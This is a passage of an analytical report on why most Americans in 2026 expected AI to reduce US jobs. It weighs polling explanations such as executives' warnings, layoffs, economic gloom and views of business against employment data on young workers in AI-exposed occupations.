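News of job cuts only partly explains the age pattern. Technology companies announced 28% of all job cuts in the first four months of 2026, and news of these cuts could worry young people hoping for office jobs and older employees who would struggle to find another one. It should also worry people aged 30 to 44, who are just as likely to have office jobs. But Gallup's published figures make a large rise in that group unlikely, unless the expectation of job losses became less common among people over 60.

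Some evidence suggests that news coverage can raise fears of this kind. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) found that concern in Latin America about losing jobs to AI peaked in 2018. It lists heavier media attention and a change in the question's wording as likely reasons, but could not separate their effects. Concern fell after that peak, so the 2026 figure may not be permanent either.

### Warnings from executives

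On May 28, 2025, about two weeks after Gallup finished that year's interviews, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. By January, Challenger described such statements as common among chief executives. CBS News reported in its article on the April layoffs that Elon Musk and other technology leaders were signaling support for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

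These warnings began in the period when the other polls suggest that opinion moved. Like Gallup's question, they are about the future number of jobs, and they come from people who decide how many workers to employ. Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs, which could help explain the large increase among young adults but doesn't explain the nine-point increase among people aged 45 to 59.

An experiment suggests that warning people "transformative AI" will arrive soon has only a small effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts of its arrival ranging from 2026 to 2060. People who saw an early date were slightly more worried than others, and their views on government safety nets did not change significantly.

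Even a small effect could be large enough to produce the six-point rise in the national figure, because only six in every hundred adults, on balance, had to change their answer, and many of them may already have been close to doing so. Participants in the experiment also read only one forecast, while the public heard repeated warnings for a year. But the researchers measured worry, and someone can come to expect fewer jobs without becoming more worried.

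Most people probably did not study the details of how AI was affecting jobs. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and found little knowledge of AI and automation but widespread pessimism about their effect on jobs. If Americans picked up only a general impression that AI was eliminating jobs, it would be hard to tell whether that impression came from an executive's warning, a layoff at a large company or a friend's story.

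### Pessimism about the economy

Americans became much gloomier about the economy in early 2026. Gallup tracks this with its Economic Confidence Index, which combines two questions from a monthly telephone poll. One is whether economic conditions are excellent, good, only fair or poor, and the other is whether they are getting better or worse. The index is the average of two differences:

index = ((excellent + good − poor) + (getting better − getting worse)) / 2

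Gallup's Economic Confidence Index can range from −100 to +100. In May 2026, 16% of respondents called economic conditions excellent or good and 49% called them poor, a difference of −33. In the same month, 20% thought conditions were getting better and 76% thought they were getting worse, a difference of −56. The average of the two differences is −44.5, which Gallup rounds to −45. Gallup's *Economic Confidence Sinks Further, Worst Since 2022* (2026) describes this as the lowest reading since October 2022. The index was −18 a year earlier, according to Gallup's *U.S. Economic Confidence Slightly Improved, Still Negative*.

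Nearly all of the decline came in the last three months. The index was about −20 in both January and February 2026 (calculated from the detailed May poll results in Gallup, 2026). It fell to −27 in March and −38 in April. Gallup's *Americans' Economic Confidence Drops in April* links the drop to the war between Iran and the US and Israel, which began on February 28 and pushed up fuel prices.

If a gloomy mood makes people pessimistic about everything, including AI, the job-loss expectation should be high whenever the index is low. The table compares the two for the four Bentley-Gallup waves. The 2023 and 2024 index values are calculated from Gallup's published answers for those months.

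| May | Economic Confidence Index | Expect fewer jobs | AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −43 | 75% | 40% |
| 2024 | −34 | 75% | 31% |
| 2025 | −18 | 73% | 31% |
| 2026 | −45 | 79% | 39% |

Americans were almost exactly as pessimistic about the economy in 2023 as in 2026, but the share expecting job losses was four points lower in 2023. Pessimism therefore can't easily explain the new high, though it could explain some of the rise since 2025. Between 2023 and 2025, economic confidence rose by 25 points on the index and the share expecting job losses fell by two. If a fall in confidence has the reverse effect at the same rate, the 27-point drop over the following year would have added about two points. But the two-point fall was within sampling error, so the contribution could be anywhere from zero to about five points.

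The share of respondents who said AI does more harm than good matches the index better, at least in the first and last years of the series. It was about 40% in 2023 and 2026, when the index was below −40. But it stayed at 31% from 2024 to 2025, while the index rose by 16 points.

Timing is the bigger problem for this hypothesis. Quinnipiac University's figure for job losses rose by 14 points between April 2025 and March 2026, while Gallup's index fell by only five, from −22 to −27. If the shift in opinion happened in the summer of 2025, economic gloom contributed almost nothing to it, because the index stayed between −14 and −20 from May to September.

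People were also not especially worried about unemployment. When Gallup asked in May 2026 for the country's most important problem, 15% named inflation or the cost of living, up from 8% in February. Only 1% named unemployment or jobs (2% among adults under 35), and less than 0.5% named advances in technology. The gloom was mostly about prices and politics, so any effect on answers about AI and jobs would have had to come through people's general mood.

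Some research suggests that people who are generally pessimistic are more likely to fear AI. *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, an analysis of a worker survey by the think tank Economic Innovation Group, found that a combination of pessimistic beliefs predicted fears about AI and jobs better than age, income, party or occupation did. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an online study in which people who were less neurotic and less lonely had more favorable views of AI.

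Both findings compare different people at a single point in time. Neuroticism is a stable trait and could not have risen across the country in a year. Pessimistic beliefs can spread that fast, but EIG's analysis doesn't show whether people who become more pessimistic then change their minds about AI. Testing this would require following the same people as their views of the economy changed.

If gloom raised job-loss expectations, they should have risen more among Republicans than among Democrats, because the index fell by 33 points among Republicans, 29 among independents and 13 among Democrats from February to May 2026. Gallup reports that trust in businesses' use of AI fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, but its article breaks the jobs answer down only by age, so this prediction can't be checked there. A party breakdown might not help much. If gloom added two points overall, the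 increases among Republicans and Democrats would differ by only a point or two, which is too little to detect with about 1,000 respondents in each group.

### More capable and more familiar AI

People may also expect fewer jobs because they have seen AI get better. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI drove worse than people fell by seven points, and the shares who thought it gave worse financial and medical advice fell by slightly less.

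Most of the people who changed their minds now rate AI as about equal to humans, which gives them a good reason to expect job losses. Employers have an incentive to replace workers with software that does the work about as well and costs less. A taxi company, for example, could save on wages by replacing its drivers with self-driving cars that are equally safe.

But these changes are probably too small to explain much of the rise. Suppose the seven in every hundred adults who changed their minds about driving had typical views on jobs in 2023. About five of them would already have expected job losses. Even if the other two now expect them as well, the national figure would rise by less than two points. The upper limit would be about 4.5 points if different people changed their minds about driving, financial advice and medical advice, but it is much more likely that the groups overlap. These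 calculations use net changes, in which opposite shifts cancel out, so more people could have changed their minds in both directions.

Gallup also did not ask these questions in 2024 or 2025, so the whole improvement may have come before May 2025, in which case it can't explain a rise after that date. The questions cover only a few tasks. People's opinion of AI may have improved more for writing, programming or customer service, where AI could affect many office jobs.

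Familiarity with AI has also grown in every age group, but better-informed people were less worried in 2024, and EIG found that workers who use AI were much less worried than others about their own careers and the economy. If knowledge and use directly reduced worry, the growth in familiarity should have made job-loss expectations less common.

A Swiss study found that acceptance of AI can fall as the technology spreads. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares surveys from before and after the boom that followed ChatGPT. The share of answers calling a proposed use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, and average acceptance fell in five of the seven situations, which included hiring and decisions about releasing prisoners. The researchers asked whether these uses were acceptable, not whether AI would eliminate jobs, but their results suggest that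 people don't necessarily become more comfortable with AI as they get used to it.

Experience with AI at work could matter more than general familiarity with it. *'I don't need help'* (O'Brien and Sanders, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 23,717 employees in February 2026. About three in ten used AI at work at least a few times a week, and about half used it once a year or never. Roughly four in ten said their employer had adopted AI, and about two-thirds of that group said AI had improved their own productivity.

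Workers who get more done with AI might conclude that their company will need fewer people. In the same survey, 23% of employees at companies that had adopted AI thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years, compared with 18% of all employees, which implies about 15% of employees elsewhere. This seems to conflict with EIG's finding, but not everyone at a company that has adopted AI uses it. Some of the most worried employees may be those who avoid the tools while their colleagues learn them. Among employees who had AI available and didn't use it, 46% said they preferred to keep working as they do now.

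The spread of AI to more workplaces can explain only a small part of the rise by itself. The share of employees who thought they were likely to lose their job to technology rose from 15% to 18% in a year. That share is eight points higher at companies that have adopted AI than at those that haven't, so adoption would have had to grow by more than 35 percentage points to produce the whole increase. This would mean that almost no employees reported adoption in 2025, since only about 40% do now. Concern must also have grown among people whose workplaces had already adopted AI or still hadn't, perhaps because their employers were using AI more heavily or because of what they read in the news.

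### Less favorable views of business

People decide what AI will do to jobs partly by judging what companies will do with it. In 2026, 61% of adults said that businesses have a positive effect on people's lives, down from 65% in 2025, according to Gallup. By the method used for the jobs answer, a change needed to exceed about 3.8 points to be statistically significant, so this one only just qualifies. The share is still well above the 55% of 2022. (Gallup describes the fall as the end of "four years of steady gains", but the survey began in 2022, so there can have been at most three annual increases.)

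Declining faith in business may have contributed to the rise, but only slightly. Someone who loses faith in business might expect companies to use AI to cut staff rather than to grow. If four in every hundred adults turned against business and had typical views on jobs, about three of them already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so the change would have added at most about one percentage point. Some people who like business also expect it to cut jobs, because they think an efficient company should.

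Rising prices may have worsened people's opinions of both business and the economy. In the 2026 survey, eight in ten adults said that businesses had raised prices more than necessary in order to increase their profits. If rising prices did make people angrier at companies, it would be wrong to count the two changes in opinion as independent causes.

The effect could also run in the opposite direction. Some of the people who became less favorable toward business in 2026, or stopped trusting it to use AI responsibly, may have done so because they had come to expect job losses. Andreas Raff, Christoph Fuchs and colleagues found that believing that AI destroys jobs can make people think less of democracy (University of Vienna, *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*). Businesses are a more obvious target for resentment over job losses than democratic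 institutions.

### Which explanations fit best

Warnings from executives and news of layoffs are the most likely main causes. Both were specifically about AI and jobs, and both grew after the 2025 interviews. They can also explain why more people expected job losses in 2026 than in 2023, when Americans were just as gloomy about the economy. The warnings fit the timing in other polls better than the layoffs do, because they began in late May 2025, while more than 80% of the AI-related layoffs came in October or later. This evidence is circumstantial and depends on a few polls with different questions, and neither cause explains the apparent lack of change among people aged 30 to 44.

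Economic pessimism probably contributed to the rise between May 2025 and May 2026, perhaps by about two points. Higher opinions of AI's abilities may have added one or two points, if those opinions rose during that year. Less favorable views of business may have added at most about one point. These estimates can't be summed because several of these factors may have influenced the same person.

The effect of news about AI is especially hard to separate from the effect of AI's progress, because progress also generates news. As the software improves, some companies cut jobs and executives talk about what they see it do, while employees try it themselves in the same months. A programmer who watches AI write code and reads about layoffs at another technology company on the same day may not know which changed her mind about job losses.

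The simplest improvement would be for Gallup to ask people who expect fewer jobs to explain why in their own words. The answers would show whether they think first of layoffs, of something an executive said or of their own use of AI, though people are not always right about their own reasons. Gallup could also add the jobs question to its quarterly workforce survey. That survey includes more than 20,000 employees in each round, so it could detect a change of about one point and date it to within a few months, although it would miss students, retired people and the unemployed.

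Gallup could test the effect of news directly with an experiment. Before asking the jobs question, it could show a random half of respondents a short report about AI-related layoffs and the other half a report on the same layoffs that doesn't mention AI. A clear difference between the two halves' answers would mean that the reason employers give for layoffs can by itself change people's expectations.

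## How the expectation compares with workers' experience and employment data

Far fewer Americans worry about their own jobs than expect the country to lose jobs. In August, 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). In May, 79% of adults said AI would reduce the total number of US jobs.

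### Worry about one's own job

In this series, Gallup asks workers whether they worry about certain things happening "to you, personally, in the near future". The share worried about technology was 22% in 2023. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), the Russian state news agency's report on the new poll, gives 13% for 2017 and 20% for 2025.

The rise over the past year is less certain than the rise since 2017. Gallup interviewed only 507 workers by telephone in August 2026, with a margin of error of up to ±6 points. If the 2025 sample was similar, a change had to be about seven points to be statistically significant, so the latest increase is borderline. The 14-point increase since 2017 is about twice that threshold. Gallup's much larger workforce survey also recorded growing concern, but in most rounds only 3% to 4% of workers called losing their job within five years "very likely".

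Sputnik reports that 34% of people aged 18 to 44 were worried about losing their own jobs, compared with 19% of those 45 and over. In the May survey, by contrast, people aged 45 to 59 were more likely than adults under 30 to expect job losses in the country. Older workers may well think that AI will shrink their profession, but that they will retire first. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) reports that worry rose among workers with and without a college degree, so education seems to matter less than age.

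Technology is now one of several common job worries. About as many workers worried about a layoff (24%) as about technology, and more (33%) worried about a cut in their benefits.

Gallup's analysis of four workforce surveys from 2023 to early 2026 linked frequent AI use at work to more anxiety about losing one's job, except among employees with well-structured management. The more anxious workers were also less satisfied and more likely to be looking for another job. The link between AI use and anxiety may not conflict with EIG's finding that AI users worry less about their careers, because someone can expect to lose a job and still feel confident of finding another.

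### Why 79% and 27% can both be reasonable

Suppose everyone is sure that AI will eliminate one job in ten by 2036 and create none. They should all answer "reduce" to the Bentley-Gallup question. But a worker with no other information would estimate a 10% chance of losing their own job, spread over ten years, and could reasonably feel no worry about the near future.

The two polls also interviewed different populations. Only workers answered the question about their own job, while the 79% includes retired people, students and the unemployed. Retired people can expect the number of jobs in the country to fall even though they have no job at risk.

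How much workers worry about losing their jobs also differs from how likely they think it is. A nurse who thinks her job has a 5% chance of disappearing may worry about it a lot, while a programmer who expects to lose his may look forward to a change.

An employer can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. If 10% of a 100-person company's employees leave each year for other jobs or retirement, and the company replaces only eight of every ten who leave, it will have about 82 employees after ten years. It will have cut about 18 jobs without giving any worker reason to fear a layoff. The people it would otherwise have hired lose out, and a survey of current employees misses them unless they have found work elsewhere.

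Some of the gap may still be wishful thinking, because people often rate their own risks as lower than other people's. But workers' predictions about their own jobs also imply large losses. In February, 18% of employees told Gallup that technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years. If they are all correct, nearly one job in five will disappear by 2031, and the economy will have to create as many new ones to keep the total level.

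### Job losses and promotions that workers attribute to AI

For a study by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, YouGov asked 1,250 employed adults between July 30 and August 4, 2026, how AI had already affected their careers. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023. About 6% said they had gotten a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% said they had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to it. In Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026), Dixon, a self-described AI pessimist, found it surprising that so few workers reported losses.

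The survey left out people who were jobless at the time, including any who had lost a job to AI and not found another, which biases the 3% downward. The unemployment rate was 4.1%, so if one in five unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the share of employed and unemployed people combined would be about 3.7%. Even if all of them had, the share would be about 7%. Neither calculation includes people who have given up looking for work.

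Other errors could make the figure too high. Three percent of employed Americans is nearly five million people, about 30 times the roughly 160,000 job cuts that employers had publicly attributed to AI from 2023 through May 2026. Employers don't announce every cut, and many small ones go unreported, but some workers probably also blame AI for losses that had other causes. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, and careless answers can greatly distort an estimate when the true share is small. If one respondent in a hundred clicked "yes" by mistake, a third of the reported losses would be errors.

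The 6% and 3% figures don't show that AI has created twice as many jobs as it has destroyed. Almost everyone who got a new job because of AI and still has it was eligible for the survey, but many people who lost a job to AI were not. The 6% also includes promotions, which don't add jobs.

Gallup has surveyed some of the people Dixon missed. According to HR Dive, a disproportionate share of the unemployed workers in that study had worked in technology or fully remotely. These workers did not specifically cite AI as the reason for their layoff, but many blamed restructuring, cost-cutting or the elimination of their role. Gallup suggested that AI might have influenced those decisions even if employers never told workers. That is possible, but employers restructured and cut costs long before they had AI.

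### Employment of young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use ADP records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, all at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 through June 2026. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how susceptible their tasks are to automation by language models, and divide them into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations. The table shows how employment changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

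| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed fifths | About +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy. Dixon notes in Fortune that Yale's Budget Lab, which tracks AI's effect on the US labor market, had come to a similar conclusion. Workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations are the exception. Had their employment grown like that of other workers their age, it would have reached 110% of its November 2022 level, but it fell to 89%:

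shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 0.19, or 19%

The same calculation gave 15% with data through July 2025, so the gap grew by four points in 11 months. Fortune (2026) gives a slightly faster rate of roughly half a point a month.

A gap this large has little effect on total employment because the group is small. Exposed occupations accounted for 57% of jobs held by people aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, so a difference of 21 percentage points in growth amounts to about 12% of that age group's jobs. The age group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be less than 1.2% of the total, while employment in the sample grew by 6%. The national effect would probably be smaller, because ADP's clients employ more people in exposed occupations than the average US firm, and some young people who couldn't get those jobs took others.

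Employers produced the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, and the rate at which they left fell at least as much as it did for other young workers. This fits Dixon's low figure for losses, since a graduate who applies for 80 jobs and gets none has not "lost a job due to AI". In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) similarly found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work and not because they leave or lose jobs faster.

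California may be different. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims to follow AI-related job losses in the state. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research by Hyman's group as suggestive evidence that layoffs are more common among college-educated workers there whose jobs are exposed to AI. California has many technology companies, so this pattern might reach the rest of the country later, or it might be particular to the state.

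Employment also seems to depend on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with the AI model Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly use it to help with their own work. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) increase in automation. Among workers aged 41 to 49, it was 2.4 points higher for each standard deviation increase in use as a helper. This may be because AI has learned what is in textbooks and manuals, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down.

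### Whether AI caused the gap

Economists soon proposed other causes. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates and that other critics pointed to overhiring by technology companies, remote work or the aftereffects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that entry-level hiring is weak because employers across the whole labor market are hiring and firing few people.

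Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The next table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth. It covers firms with records going back to 2018. The margins of error are calculated from the published standard errors.

| Adjusted for differences between occupations in | Difference in employment growth | Margin of error |
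|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8.0 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9.0 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points | ±10.4 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11.2 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and remote work explains little. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring in tech can't be the main cause. But adjusting for education halves the gap, which is then no longer statistically significant at the 95% level.

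The adjustment for education correctly removes a false effect if employers became less interested in young graduates for some reason unrelated to AI. But if AI is replacing the work that young graduates do, the adjustment removes part of the real effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favors the second explanation but doesn't prove it.

Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add in the summary of *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. They call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much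 of the gap AI caused. Brynjolfsson told Fortune that whatever is happening is not going away.

Other researchers are also divided. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) says in a policy brief that further studies in the US and UK have found weaker hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI since 2022. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) lists four studies that found sizable declines and four that found limited effects or other explanations.

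Fairlie and Wu's own results belong in the second group. They used the government's monthly household survey to examine graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left school. They concentrated on June, July and August, when new graduates look for work and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. The group's unemployment rate in summer 2026 was not unusually high compared with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the rate still did not increase significantly.

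The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's data but does not appear among the programmers in the ADP records. Fairlie and Wu's comparison also begins in 2022, so if hiring had worsened gradually since then, the earlier summers would already include part of the decline and 2026 would not stand out. Their results do count against a sudden collapse in the job market for graduates, which some executives had predicted for this year.

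In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a 2026 paper from Apollo, Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using actual Claude use to measure exposure. In the most exposed occupations, they report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found changes in employment but hardly any in base pay. Edlich and Slok did not examine young workers separately, so they could easily have missed a fall in entry-level hiring. Their pay estimate is also hard to accept in full because it implies a 24.3% decline for service workers, an enormous effect for AI to have had in so short a time.

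### Experts' expectations and the official projection

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, report that 39% of AI experts expected fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. They also report that 25% of the experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public.

Pew surveyed 1,013 people who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. They know more than most people about what AI can do, but not necessarily about how labor markets respond to it. Many also earn their living from AI. They answered between August and October 2024, and AI has improved a lot since then. The public has also become more pessimistic, and the experts may have too.

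About three-quarters of both the experts and the public expected fewer cashiers, while 62% of the experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Only 39% of the experts expected fewer jobs overall, so many must have thought that growth in other occupations would make up for these losses.

The heads of AI companies also disagree with one another. Fairlie and Wu contrast Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level work with the view of Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he had expected more displacement by now. All three have a commercial interest in how people see AI.

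The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that publishes official employment figures, projected in August 2025 that the US would gain 5.2 million jobs, or 3.1%, between 2024 and 2034. That was still the official projection when Gallup interviewed people in May 2026, and it contradicts what 79% of them expected. But BLS assumes full employment in the final year of its projections, which rules out mass unemployment. It then estimates how many people will want jobs and which industries will employ them. The projection therefore shows what a normal decade would look like and is weak evidence that AI won't disrupt employment.

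### The case that AI will reduce total employment

Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work and left people free to do others. A tractor could replace a farmhand, but it could not do the office job that the farmhand's daughter took. AI might be able to do that office job and also much of the new work that growth creates. If so, displaced workers would have fewer jobs to move into, because employers could give new tasks to software from the start.

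Modest job losses would be enough to reduce total employment. BLS expects growth of only 3.1% over a decade, mainly because the population is aging, so a net loss of about 0.3% of jobs a year would cancel it. The young workers' gap in the ADP data amounts to less than 1.2% of jobs over 43 months. At that pace, it would reach a little over 3% in ten years, about the same as the projected growth. This is a generous upper estimate because it attributes the entire gap to AI and doesn't account for young people who found other work, but it also assumes that AI never affects anyone over 25.

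Ten years may also be too short for the economy to adjust. A laid-off claims processor in Ohio would need time to retrain and move before working as an electrician in Arizona, and a graduate who spends two years looking for a first job misses experience that would have helped them get the next one. The ADP data already show signs of incomplete adjustment. Among people aged 22 to 25, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most but not all of the lost jobs, while employment grew in every older age group.

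Employment can also fall without high unemployment. If wages drop in the jobs that remain, some older workers will retire early and some parents will stop working because their pay no longer covers childcare. They would not count as unemployed, but there would be fewer jobs.

### The case that new demand and new tasks will make up for the losses

When AI makes a worker more productive, the product usually becomes cheaper, and customers buy more of it. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls in line with the labor needed for each unit, then:

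employment after / employment before = (productivity gain)^(elasticity − 1)

AI can shrink one occupation and expand another, depending on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If AI doubles what each accountant can do, the number of accountants falls by 29% when the elasticity of demand is 0.5. When the elasticity is 1.5, the number rises by 41%, because small businesses that could never afford an accountant now hire one.

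Even where employment falls, people spend the savings on other things. A family that pays less for insurance and tax advice has more to spend on restaurants, home repairs or care for a grandparent, and those businesses need staff. This is the main reason economists doubt that productivity growth reduces the total number of jobs for long. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that in earlier waves of technology, people were able to turn to other kinds of work, so employment continued and real wages rose.

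If AI makes some kinds of labor less valuable, employers may also keep the workers and pay them less, as Edlich and Slok think is already happening. Companies also adopt technology slowly, because they have to reorganize their work and persuade customers to accept the result. This delay gives the rest of the economy time to create other jobs.

New demand will create jobs for people only as long as they remain better or cheaper than AI at enough of the work customers want, or customers insist on a person. This condition held for every earlier technology, but history can't show whether it will hold for AI. If AI and robots could do all human work at a lower cost, cheaper products and new tasks would mostly create more work for machines.

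The evidence so far suggests that AI has reduced employment among young workers but not total employment. It seems quite possible that by 2036 there will be modestly fewer jobs than there would have been without AI, which would make the majority right on the strict reading of Gallup's question. For the number of jobs to fall below today's level, AI would have to eliminate several million more jobs than it creates, and nothing close to that has appeared in the employment data so far.

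### Why the data can't yet settle a claim about 2036

Slow and fast job loss look almost identical in their first years. If AI eliminated a net 0.1% of today's US jobs each year, or about 160,000, the loss after ten years would be 1%. If the yearly loss started at the same level but doubled every two years, the total would be about 7.5%. After three years, however, the losses would be 0.3% and 0.44%. The difference of about 230,000 jobs would be too small to distinguish from the effects of interest rates, immigration and ordinary revisions to the figures.

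The data cover less than four years, and companies used AI much less in the first of those years than they do now. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argues that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. If he is even partly right, most of the data come from a period when AI could do little to replace workers. The absence of widespread job losses up to 2025 would then be weak evidence of what better AI will do, and the fall in hiring of young workers, which began well before December 2025, would be harder to blame on AI.

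Researchers can't observe what employment would have been without AI, so they compare occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. But AI may affect both groups. If graduates who can't find programming jobs take work in less exposed occupations, employment there rises, and the difference between the groups overstates the national job loss. If office workers who lose their jobs spend less in shops and restaurants, employment there falls, and the difference understates the loss.

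Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't know whether the gap for young workers will grow faster, level off or reverse, and they now update their main results every month. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if the gap spread to workers in their thirties and forties, or if people in exposed occupations began losing jobs faster rather than only taking longer to find them. If the young workers' gap closed while companies went on adopting AI, the expectation 79% of Americans expressed in May would be harder to defend.
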